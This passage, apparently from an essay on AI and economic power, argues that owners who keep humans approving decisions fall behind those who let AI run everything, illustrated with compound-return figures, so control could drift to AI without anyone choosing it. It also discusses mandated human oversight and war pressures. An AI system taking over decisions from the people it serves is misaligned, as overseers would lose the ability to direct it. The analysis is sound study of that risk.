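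The two sides are partly discussing different things, because owners could keep receiving the profits while having very little say in the economy's direction. The critic argues persuasively that owners would probably stay rich if AI remained honest and obedient. It is less clear that they would keep making the important decisions, because that depends on how much human control costs.

Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes. One lets AI manage everything and earns 7 percent a year, while the other insists on understanding and approving the main decisions and earns 6 percent. After 50 years, the careful owner still has about 38 percent of their combined wealth. If approving decisions reduced the return to 2 percent, the careful owner would have only about 8 percent.

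If human control puts owners at little disadvantage, they can keep it, and the more likely danger is a human elite. If the disadvantage is large, each owner has a reason to give up control, and power could pass to AI without anyone choosing that outcome. Governments could reduce this pressure by requiring every company to keep people in charge of certain decisions, since no company would then fall behind for doing so. Countries at war would find it much harder to agree on such a rule, because a delay of a few minutes might do them more harm than any company suffers in a year.
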